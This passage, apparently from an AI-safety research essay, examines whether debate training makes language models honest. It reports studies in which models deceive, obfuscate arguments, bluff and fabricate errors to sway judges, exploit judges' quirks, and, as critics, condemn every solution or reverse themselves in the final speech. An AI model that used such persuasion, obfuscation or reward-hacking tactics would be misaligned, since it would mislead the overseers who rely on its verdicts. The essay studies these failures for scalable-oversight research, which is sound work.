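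Consistency may be easier for a model than for a human liar, though. The model could answer every question as if an arsonist had burned down the warehouse and as little else as possible had changed, rather than memorise a list of lies. Two copies that filled in the details of that world in the same way would agree without coordinating. A lie like this reuses most of the honest debater's knowledge and adds one false assumption.

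### Whether models find the truth easier to learn

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides some direct evidence that training favors true answers over random errors but not over errors that follow a consistent rule. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that merely reproduced its training data would give each solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same contrast, at about 55–57% for random errors and 50% for consistent ones.

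The one exception came when the false rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the later steps correct. The 86-million-parameter model then gave the right solution 56% of the time. This condition most resembles an argument with a single flaw, but the effect is small and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

An earlier version of the paper proposed that models resist a falsehood more strongly when it takes longer to describe. The simplicity argument relies on a similar claim. Krestnikov withdrew the proposal after better measurements showed no such effect. The results cast doubt on the idea that a coherent falsehood is inherently harder to learn than the truth, but these models were trained only to predict text, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would do.

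Fully trained chat models do seem to stick to honest answers more consistently than deceptive ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and you will lose a raise if you correct the mistake. The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and more often if they reasoned first. When the researchers reworded the dilemmas, sampled fresh answers, or added noise to the models' internal activations, deceptive answers flipped much more often than honest ones.

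Some of that difference is unsurprising, because a model that usually answers honestly will tend to return to honesty when asked again. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by taking pairs of internal states that had led to the same kind of answer and moving gradually from one to the other. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the answer broke down somewhere along 31 of 192 paths between deceptive states, but on none of the 192 paths between honest ones. The researchers infer that deception occupies smaller and more scattered regions of the model's internal space. A Qwen model showed only a slight difference, and only after they added noise.

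All these models had already been through the later training that makes a chatbot helpful and usually honest. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether that training made the deceptive answers fragile. If it did, further training that rewarded winning could presumably make them less fragile. The models also only recommended a course of action and never had to defend a false claim against an opponent.

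### Persuasion as a rival rule

Debate training rewards winning, so a model might learn to say whatever persuades the judge. The simplicity argument compares honesty with lying and leaves out this strategy, which covers true and false statements alike and so needs no separate mechanism for lying. The strategy requires a good model of the judge, but so does honest debating, since an honest debater who ignores what the judge finds convincing will lose to one who doesn't. Honesty may therefore be no simpler than its main competitor, saying whatever persuades the judge. Barnes and Christiano expected that where nobody has the true answer, any reward scheme would probably favour answers that sound plausible to the supervisors over the answers the model thinks best.

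Barnes and Christiano give an example where a debater can beat an honest opponent by following a rule simpler than honesty, which is to sound a little surer than the opponent. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater reports 98%, and the dishonest one reports 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a score that penalizes confident mistakes heavily enough to make accurate reporting the best policy on average.

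Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models stick to their own views when the goal is to win a debate. They put 300 opinion questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They repeated and reworded each question, kept the 145 on which every model gave stable answers, and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs. Each model then chose a side to defend before a judge, whom the researchers described as likely to hold the opposite view.

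When given a description of the judge, all four models abandoned their own side much more often than they did without one. The prospect of an opponent did not reliably discourage this, since the two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate than before arguing unopposed. The models were instructed to convince the judge, and arguing the other side of a moral dilemma differs from lying about a fact. Still, the result shows that current models readily follow the persuasion rule when asked to, even without debate training.

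A dishonest strategy may be even simpler than that. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a model that learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, in a way that a monitoring model did not notice. The model might have planned to conceal this, or it might have picked up a reflex to write harshly about certain nationalities. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, similarly found that models playing guessing games and trading stocks could appear deceptive without the mechanism one would suspect. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, another model that read the reasoning up to the decision could recognise an upcoming honest recommendation 97% of the time, but did no better than chance on deceptive ones. A debater that deceives by reflex doesn't need a false story, so it avoids the effort of keeping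 track of one.

Habits like these could also spread easily from one subject to another. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had six models bid for contracts. The client, played by another model, saw only the bidders' public claims. After a session, each bidder reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers steered some bidders towards deception and others towards honesty, then tested the resulting strategies in nine new scenarios. The deceptive strategies of Gemini and Qwen won every time, while Qwen's honest strategy won 67% of the time. The researchers conclude that deception is a general skill, whereas effective honesty has to fit the particular case. This makes some sense, because exaggeration works for any contract, but an honest bid depends on what the bidder can do.

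This comparison is imperfect, however. By the paper's count, the supposedly honest versions of Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders that nobody had steered. The bidders also rewrote text instead of updating their parameters. In separate sessions without rewriting, rivals could challenge each other over several turns, but a rival has little basis for a challenge without seeing the other bidder's records, and at least 80% of these sessions still contained a falsehood.

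### Whether the true side argues better

If honest arguments are easier to make, they should also tend to win. Carro and colleagues found some support for this in full debates on their 145 questions. Each model argued both sides, speaking three times per debate, before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This time the judge was told to be objective instead of being given a personality. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

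Carro and colleagues also gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments, one for and one against a belief held by the model that wrote both, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. This seems to contradict the finding that models lost more often when they argued against their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, as it does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison holds.

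The judge's own opinions may explain the first result more simply. When different models debated the same question simultaneously, Haiku picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs played a large part. Some of the questions are also very one-sided, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications that they don't have. If Haiku mostly shares the other models' views, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's too. The higher win rate would then be weak evidence about how hard it is to lie. The quality ratings suggest that models can write clearly for a side they don't believe in without much difficulty.

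People don't seem to find true claims much more persuasive either, at least from a single adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.5 discuss reasoning questions with 123 students. On the last question, deliberately chosen because the student was unsure about it, GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's original answer. It succeeded 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the paper's four experiments, the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident. Unlike the judge of a debate, these students had no second adviser who could point out false statements.

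The best-known early evidence that an opponent makes the difference is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who could not see the story. The researchers made debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly by sampling up to 16 arguments and keeping the one another model predicted the judge would prefer. They compared debate with consultancy, where the model has no opponent.

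| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The table shows the share of questions that judges answered correctly. As debaters became more persuasive, those defending the right answer gained more than those defending the wrong one, so the judge's accuracy rose. In consultancy, those defending the wrong answer gained more, and accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so optimisation had more room to improve the wrong side, perhaps by finding deceptive approaches.

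The judge may explain part of the contrast. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the model judge in consultancy accepted what it was told roughly 90% of the time. Michael adds that later work with a better-calibrated judge still found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

The correct side did better because the story contradicted false answers. This matters for the simplicity argument because it is different from false answers being harder for a model to construct. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, so both sides had to work with the same evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool, the dishonest debater could invent a story that supported its answer, and the judge couldn't have known. According to Michael, Google DeepMind did not get positive results for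 debate on exam questions with no hidden text. When human judges chose the wrong answer in Khan and colleagues' debates, it was usually because the honest debater had argued badly, often with poorly chosen quotations.

### Why obfuscation avoids most of the cost

An obfuscating debater makes very few false claims. In the ten-level logical example, 1,023 of the 1,024 final claims are true, and the debater can answer questions about those from the same knowledge an honest debater would use. The debater doesn't know which claim is false, so doesn't have to remember a lie.

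Looking for contradictions doesn't help much either. If the conclusion is false, at least one of the 1,024 claims must be false, but any 1,023 of them can all be true. A judge who compared a thousand of the claims would therefore find no contradiction among them or with the honest debater's position.

Cross-examination fails for a related reason. It works against a liar who has settled every detail in advance because the honest debater can go straight to the false one, but only if she knows which one it is. An obfuscator can commit to every detail without showing her which one to attack.

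The honest debater may also have more work to do than the simplicity argument assumes, because experts can't always explain how they know something. A doctor may recognise a rare disease immediately because she has seen it before, but find it hard to argue for her diagnosis. Two copies of her could give a layperson different explanations for the same correct diagnosis, and the opponent would present that as an inconsistency.

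Choosing suitable subclaims is still a skill that a truthful debater doesn't need, so simplicity slightly favours honesty. But a model that believes a wrong answer and defends it with a muddled argument may obfuscate without learning any extra skill.

Simplicity and consistency are therefore fairly good reasons to expect less fabrication, provided that the opponent knows the facts, can question a saved copy of the debater and can show the judge evidence, but they are weak reasons to expect less obfuscation. A preference for simple solutions might determine which strategy a model learns when the strategies earn nearly equal rewards, but it probably couldn't stop the model from learning to obfuscate if obfuscation regularly won more debates.

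## How far the starting model decides what training finds

A preference for simple strategies matters only among the strategies the model tries. Reinforcement learning can't reward an obfuscated argument that the model never produces. What the model produces at first depends on its pretraining, earlier fine-tuning and prompt.

### How often a tactic has to appear

Suppose a model uses some tactic with probability *p* in each debate. The chance that it uses the tactic at least once in *N* debates is

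1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

One 2026 training run on competition mathematics held 512 debates per step for 100 steps, or 51,200 in all. In a run of that size, the chances are:

| Starting frequency of the tactic | Chance that it appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% |
| 1 in a million | 5% |

A single appearance is rarely enough, though. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a model needs. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a locked chest, but a few chests open only with another tool, such as a hammer. After the key has failed twice, another tool is more likely to work. They controlled how often the training data showed a player switching tools at that point.

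The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which compared groups of attempts at the same puzzle. A model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Models learned to switch in about one run in ten when the researchers expected 10 groups to contain a winning switch, in about half of runs when they expected 35, and in about nine in ten when they expected 80.

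By that count, a tactic that appears in one debate in 10,000 would probably not become common in a run of 51,200 debates, even though it would almost certainly appear. If the debates come in groups of eight and the tactic always wins, it wins in only about five groups. To win in 35 groups, it would have to appear about once in 1,460 debates. The threshold of 35 comes from one small puzzle world, and it changed when the researchers changed the learning rate or the optimizer. Scores from a debate judge who votes several times are also finer than scores in the puzzle, where a chest either opens or stays shut, so the threshold for debate could be quite different.

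When the training data showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training also removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the models had given it. The key worked most of the time, so training kept reinforcing it, while the models hardly ever tried the hammer. The simple growth model leaves out this effect, because in that model any tactic with an advantage grows from the first update. In a real run, an obfuscated argument that the model doesn't sample loses probability to the arguments it does sample.

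With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which no run had learned before. Reusing puzzles also helped, even with the same number of groups, because the chance of a winning switch grew faster on puzzles the model had already practised.

In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles tested, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. The same starting model could succeed with one group size and fail with another. If debate training behaves similarly, a developer who runs it once and sees no obfuscation can't be confident that a second run would also show none.

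Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds before training because they knew which action to count. To do the same for obfuscation, a developer would need a way to recognise obfuscated arguments.

A theoretical result suggests that cleverer exploration would not remove the problem. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies algorithms that learn by sampling from a pretrained model, and proves that their minimum running time depends on coverage, which is roughly how likely the pretrained model is to produce good responses. An algorithm might need few scored examples, but it would still need that time to find them. The proof covers a simplified kind of model.

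Reinforcement learning often seems to improve large models mainly by making them use their existing abilities more reliably. In one training project described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that training can also match different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data. That data contains many long, bad arguments, such as methods for trisecting an angle with ruler and compass or designs for perpetual motion machines. But experts can usually find the mistakes in these, so copying them would not be enough against a capable opponent.

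### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

Some training methods also penalise a model for moving away from its starting policy. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, then

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets RL with a KL penalty as updating a belief, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Overcoming a strong prior takes a lot of evidence.

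Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. Training can then make an argument that earns the full reward at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to one that earns nothing. An obfuscated argument that started with a probability of one in a million would reach about 2%, and only if every other argument earned nothing. When the debaters are evenly matched, ordinary arguments earn about half the reward, so the largest possible gain over them is e⁵, or about 150-fold. The obfuscated argument would then reach a probability of roughly one in 6,700.

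The invented advantages in the growth model were smaller still, at 0.3 for obfuscation and 0.2 for the judge exploit. With these values and β at 0.1, obfuscation would rise from one in a million arguments to about 20 in a million, and the exploit from 1% to 7%. The growth model gives the same result if training stops after ten units of time, since 1/β is 10. β would have to fall to about 0.02 for obfuscation to make up half of all arguments if one argument can combine both tactics, or to about 0.01 if each argument can use only one.

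### Why neither limit is firm

Developers often use a weak penalty or none. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better results without one. As β approaches zero, the limit on how much a tactic can grow disappears. In the chest puzzles, a run with a strong penalty needed only about 50% more successful groups.

Developers can also loosen the penalty by resetting it, so that it measures distance from the current model instead of the original one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* rounds of this have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by *k*. With β at 0.1, a second round raises the limit from 22,000-fold to about 485 million-fold. In the paper's experiments, resetting and a lower β gave similar reward-model scores, but resetting gave significantly better true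 performance. The formula for the optimum doesn't explain that difference, because it leaves out the path training takes.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance acts as an implicit one. A developer who instead trains until the results stop improving loses some of that protection.

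Another weakness of the sampling formula is that it assumes *p* stays fixed. Suppose a tactic needs six separate choices, and the model makes each one time in ten. The whole tactic appears once in a million debates. But if one of those choices raises the win rate by itself, it appears in about 5,100 of 51,200 debates, and training can make it common. The full tactic is then ten times as likely as before, and the same can happen with the next choice.

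In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on an invented grammar, in which each step replaces a string of letters with a single letter, such as "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for ending with the right letter. Some problems were too long to solve one replacement at a time, because the model would run out of space. On the two hardest sets of problems, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several replacements into one step. Training strengthened the single replacements first, and merged steps became more common than single ones only after about 12,500 updates.

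The researchers found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 overlong problems within 16 attempts, but before, it had rarely solved such problems even in 1,024 attempts. It also learned a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly to seven of nine circuits.

Obfuscation could develop in the same gradual way, because language models can already split a claim into parts and pick a supporting point that is hard to check.

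The starting model still mattered in the grammar experiment. Models that had rarely seen several replacements in a row never reliably learned to merge them. A comparison model that had seen replacements more often, but mostly not in a row, did little better. Training also suppressed invalid shortcuts, because they appeared more often in attempts that ended with the wrong letter. In a debate, an invalid step hurts the debater only if the opponent or the judge catches it, so debate training might keep shortcuts that training on the grammar task would have eliminated.

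Merging two replacements saves some space, even if merging four would save more, whereas the hammer example has no useful partial version because a model either switches tools in time or doesn't. Partial obfuscation is useful against an opponent who has to guess, but it mostly loses to one who knows a little about every subclaim. The opponent's quality therefore affects whether a model can discover obfuscation during training, as well as how much reward obfuscation earns once the model has learned it.

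If a model engaged in exploration hacking, how often it used a tactic at the start of training would also be a poor guide to what it can do.

### Searching without training

Training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes imitate them by sampling many outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores highest. This is best-of-N. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a nested version of it in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*:

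1. A model writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. The same model writes 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version of the debate, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
3. A weaker judge says whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "yes", compared with "no", is the proposer's score.
4. The researchers calculate which critique a critic would use if it drew *m* critiques at random and kept the most damaging one.
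5. They calculate which solution a proposer would submit if it drew *n* solutions and kept the one with the best score against that critic.
6. They check how often that solution is correct.

A larger *n* or *m* represents more training for the corresponding player. When *n* is 10, the proposer submits the best-scoring of its 50 solutions 18% of the time, compared with 2% if it chose at random.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions were competitive programming problems, theorems to prove in the formal language Lean, and grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. Gould and colleagues picked questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right, to leave room for improvement.

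Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made the proposer less accurate on the programming problems, even as its win rate rose. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the damage on the programming and Lean problems, where the proposer won less often but was right more often. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean problems. Giving the proposer extra space to think instead, up to the length of a full debate, helped less than debate on the programming problems and puzzles, but more on the Lean problems.

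Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques barely changed accuracy compared with using an ordinary one. Gould and colleagues treat this result as inconclusive because their estimates became noisier as they selected more heavily, and the questions may have been too easy. In a follow-up comment, they report that averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helps a great deal, but picking out the most damaging one adds little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round.

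One pair of published critiques shows how selection can reward a mistake. A proposer gave a wrong formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. Both critiques tested it on a centre point with two neighbours, for which the formula gives 6. The correct value is 5, because visiting one neighbour and returning takes two moves, and reaching the other takes three more on average. The weaker critique calculated 6 and found no error there, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the proposer's chance fell to zero. The winning critique was right that the formula fails in this case, but its own calculation was also wrong. A critic that learned from this success might become better at finding counterexamples, or merely more likely to give a number that differs from the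 proposer's.

Best-of-*n* can find mistakes like this one because the starting model can already make them, but it can't find tactics that the starting model hardly ever uses. Keeping the best of *n* samples makes any particular output at most *n* times as likely, so with *n* = 10, a tactic that starts at one in a million can reach at most one in 100,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.4 for *n* = 10. Making a one-in-a-million tactic appear in half of all arguments requires a divergence of at least 6.2.

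The sample was also small. The 28 questions produced 1,400 solutions, which had about a 0.14% chance of including a one-in-a-million argument. The 1.4 million rebuttals might well have included one, but a single rebuttal would hardly have affected the averages. The debaters also wrote without private reasoning, to save money, so they had no chance to plan a complicated deception.

Gould and colleagues recognise that best-of-N differs from training. It selects separately for each question, so it can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on others. They consider success with best-of-N necessary for debate training to work, but not sufficient. The method seems most useful for predicting which familiar tactics training will strengthen first. These results show no obfuscation, but that is very weak evidence about what longer training would produce.

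### Whether the starting point washes out

The initial conditions of a debate run are the model's weights and the debaters' prompts when training begins. Its training dynamics depend on the order of speeches, the judge's criteria and how the debaters earn reward. Some researchers who train debaters suspect that the initial conditions may stop mattering as training gets larger, which would make the rules of the game more important than the choice of starting model.

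Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence for this in the experiment where their proposer learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers. They told it to solve each problem privately and then write a convincing solution with one subtle mistake, such as a sign error. At first the proposer followed the instruction clumsily, making unexplained leaps and sometimes mentioning that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. By late in training, it behaved just like a proposer with the usual prompt, and its peak accuracy was similar.

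The proposer recovered even without a critic, so the judge's preference for correct solutions was enough to override the prompt. The recovery did not always last. One version had no critic and a weakened judge, which answered in under fifty words without reasoning first. In that version, the proposer seems to have spent about a fifth of the run learning to ignore the instruction, and then it started to exploit the judge.

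The researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. Training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing, or the judge from believing it, although the proposer still became about as accurate as usual. The prompt may not have been the main cause, because critics with the ordinary prompt also made up quotations in front of the weakened judge. A critic gets more reward when the proposer loses, so the instruction to attack correct solutions matched what its reward encouraged.

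The effect of an honest prompt did not last through training either. The ordinary prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved like a critic prompted to make the strongest possible case against the proposer.

These results suggest that reward can override a prompt in either direction. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave for future work misbehaviour that a model has learned in training. A prompt makes some behaviours less common without removing the abilities behind them. The misled proposer could still solve the problems, and presumably gave enough correct answers for training to reinforce them.

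The experiment's prompt made planted mistakes common from the start, so the proposer did not have to discover them, but training still favoured correct solutions. Hiding a mistake therefore probably gets less reward than being right on problems that a model can learn to solve. Obfuscated arguments might get more reward than these planted mistakes, because a planted mistake is in a specific place where the critic can find it.

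The starting model probably has little lasting effect when it already tries the more rewarding strategy fairly often. It matters more when it rarely tries that strategy, as in the chest puzzles, or lacks the habits needed to build it, as in the grammar experiment. It can also matter when training has more than one stable outcome, as in the example by Lechner and colleagues, where a proposer that began with the wrong answer could keep winning.

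Rare tactics are also more likely to appear in longer runs. A run a thousand times as long as the one with 51,200 debates would include a one-in-a-million tactic about 51 times, even if training had not yet made it more common. A developer who starts with an honest model and hopes it stays honest because obfuscation is rare has reason to worry if training erases the effects of the starting model. The same process that removed the instruction to give wrong answers could remove the model's initial honesty wherever dishonesty earns more reward.

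## What language models have learned when trained to win debates

Few groups have trained language models to debate and published the results. The earliest experiments used reading-comprehension questions and assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the models could not learn to choose the true answer. The experiments could still test whether training the debaters makes it easier or harder for a judge to find the truth.

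### Debaters with assigned answers

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Radhakrishnan, describes experiments with versions of Claude 2. Each question had two possible answers and concerned a long passage that the judge could not see. Two debaters argued for opposite answers, and software marked which of their quotations came from the passage. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, because earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with an opponent. Reinforcement learning rewarded each argument according to how strongly the judge preferred the answer it supported.

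The debaters learned to win more often. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the models were learning to pick the best evidence for whichever side they had. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But the judge was also learning from the correct answers, and these figures average over debaters of every skill level, so the gain came from the judge's training. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

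In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters but not the judge. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote two speeches at each turn, and training made it favour the one that left the judge more confident in its side. Each debater spoke twice and could use the second speech to answer the opponent's first. The model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67% afterwards. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was about four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Its accuracy did not improve when the researchers trained a model to persuade it without an opponent.

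The evidence suggests that the debaters did not learn to expose each other's mistakes. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% of the time when it read a case for each answer by models that had never seen the opposing case. It also did as well in debates with one speech per side, where neither side could reply. The clearest change was that the trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, which gave the judge more evidence to work with, whichever side the quotations came from.

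The opponent may still have mattered during training, because an unsupported claim looks weak beside a well-supported one. Models trained without an opponent became repetitive, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both kinds of model with GPT-4o as the judge, without training it for the role. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For the models trained without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the original judge's quirks.

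These experiments gave the debaters little reason to obfuscate, because a debater gains nothing by making its mistakes hard to refute if the judge mostly ignores refutations. Arnesen and colleagues do not rule out that stronger models would discover obfuscated arguments.

### A critic that attacked everything

Later experiments let the model choose its own answer, as the 2018 proposal intended. Researchers who published their first results in July 2026 found that when debaters chose their own answers in the usual two-sided format, they often presented essentially the same solution, then agreed with each other or argued over trivial details. The researchers got more useful disagreement from the one-sided proposer-and-critic format.

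Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, played both the proposer and the critic. The problems were the harder ones from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In a two-turn debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. In a four-turn debate, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer without a critic and another on the true answers. They reported a single run of each kind.

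The proposer became more accurate on new problems in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers, as the researchers had hoped. With Qwen itself as the judge, the results of the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because it could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, insisting it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In four-turn debates, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger Qwen judge also began to reject more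 correct solutions, but more gradually.

The proposer kept improving even while the judge rejected its correct answers, because training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the average. If the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, a correct solution still scores five times as high on average, so training still favors correct answers. This advantage disappears only if the judge treats correct and incorrect solutions alike, for example by rejecting everything.

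A dishonest critic can therefore do less harm than a dishonest proposer, particularly if developers discard the critic after training. For this reason, some researchers are willing to tolerate bad critiques. But as the judge rejects more solutions of both kinds, the difference in reward becomes harder to detect, and the proposer learns more slowly.

The researchers who trained the Qwen debaters attribute the critic's behaviour to the debate rules. The critic is rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, not for being honest, and it speaks last in both formats. They expect other models to behave similarly under these rules. They suggest penalising the critic if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether such changes would fix the problem or just lead the critic to find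 subtler ways to mislead the judge.

The proposer's improvement is weak evidence for debate, because the researchers ran each setting only once and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. The evidence about the critic is better, because the published transcripts clearly show its tactics and both judges' errors followed the same pattern.

### Limiting what the critic can say

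Kenton and colleagues used a similar one-sided format in August 2026 and got more encouraging results. Their debater was a model roughly comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for high-school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them alone. The debater initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

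| How the proposer was trained | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. But the gain was only about two percentage points, and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and calculated a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence.

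The paper places more emphasis on what happened after accuracy peaked. Accuracy later fell when there was no critic but stayed near its peak when there was one. This stability would be valuable to developers who can't tell when to stop training because they have no answer key. However, debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only about half of each batch of training examples went to improving the proposer's solutions.

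The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and around 0 if they are unrelated to it. The coefficient falls if the judge becomes either too lenient or too harsh. If the proposer had been getting steadily better at hiding mistakes from both the critic and the judge, the coefficient should have fallen. Its stability is some evidence that the proposer did not learn to do this on a large scale, though a few well-hidden mistakes would hardly have affected it.

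These results depended on restricting the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that a proposer has almost nothing to learn from if it loses whatever it writes. The Qwen proposer avoided this, perhaps because its judge still accepted enough correct solutions to tell them apart from wrong ones.

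The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and to reduce the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Under these limits it developed two main tactics. One was to point out steps that the proposer had actually skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number should be real or complex. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

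One published debate shows the first tactic working as intended. The problem was to find the smallest possible product of two sums of ratios, given that the two sums add up to 8. The proposer showed that the first sum must be at least about 3.62, assumed that it could equal 3.62, and got a product of about 15.86. The critic replied that the sum can't take that value, because the three unknown ratios would have to be the roots of an equation that has only one real root. The critic was right, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge tried at length to solve the problem and failed, but it confirmed the critic's point and so rejected the solution.

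In another debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but the critic claimed that the solution's treatment of a special case contradicted the rest of it. The judge worked through the algebra, found no contradiction, and sided with the proposer. Bluffs like this do little harm if the judge can check them.

When allowed 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debates, though the proposer's accuracy held up. The blog post describes critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Because of results like these, the team expects unrestricted debaters to hack the judge.

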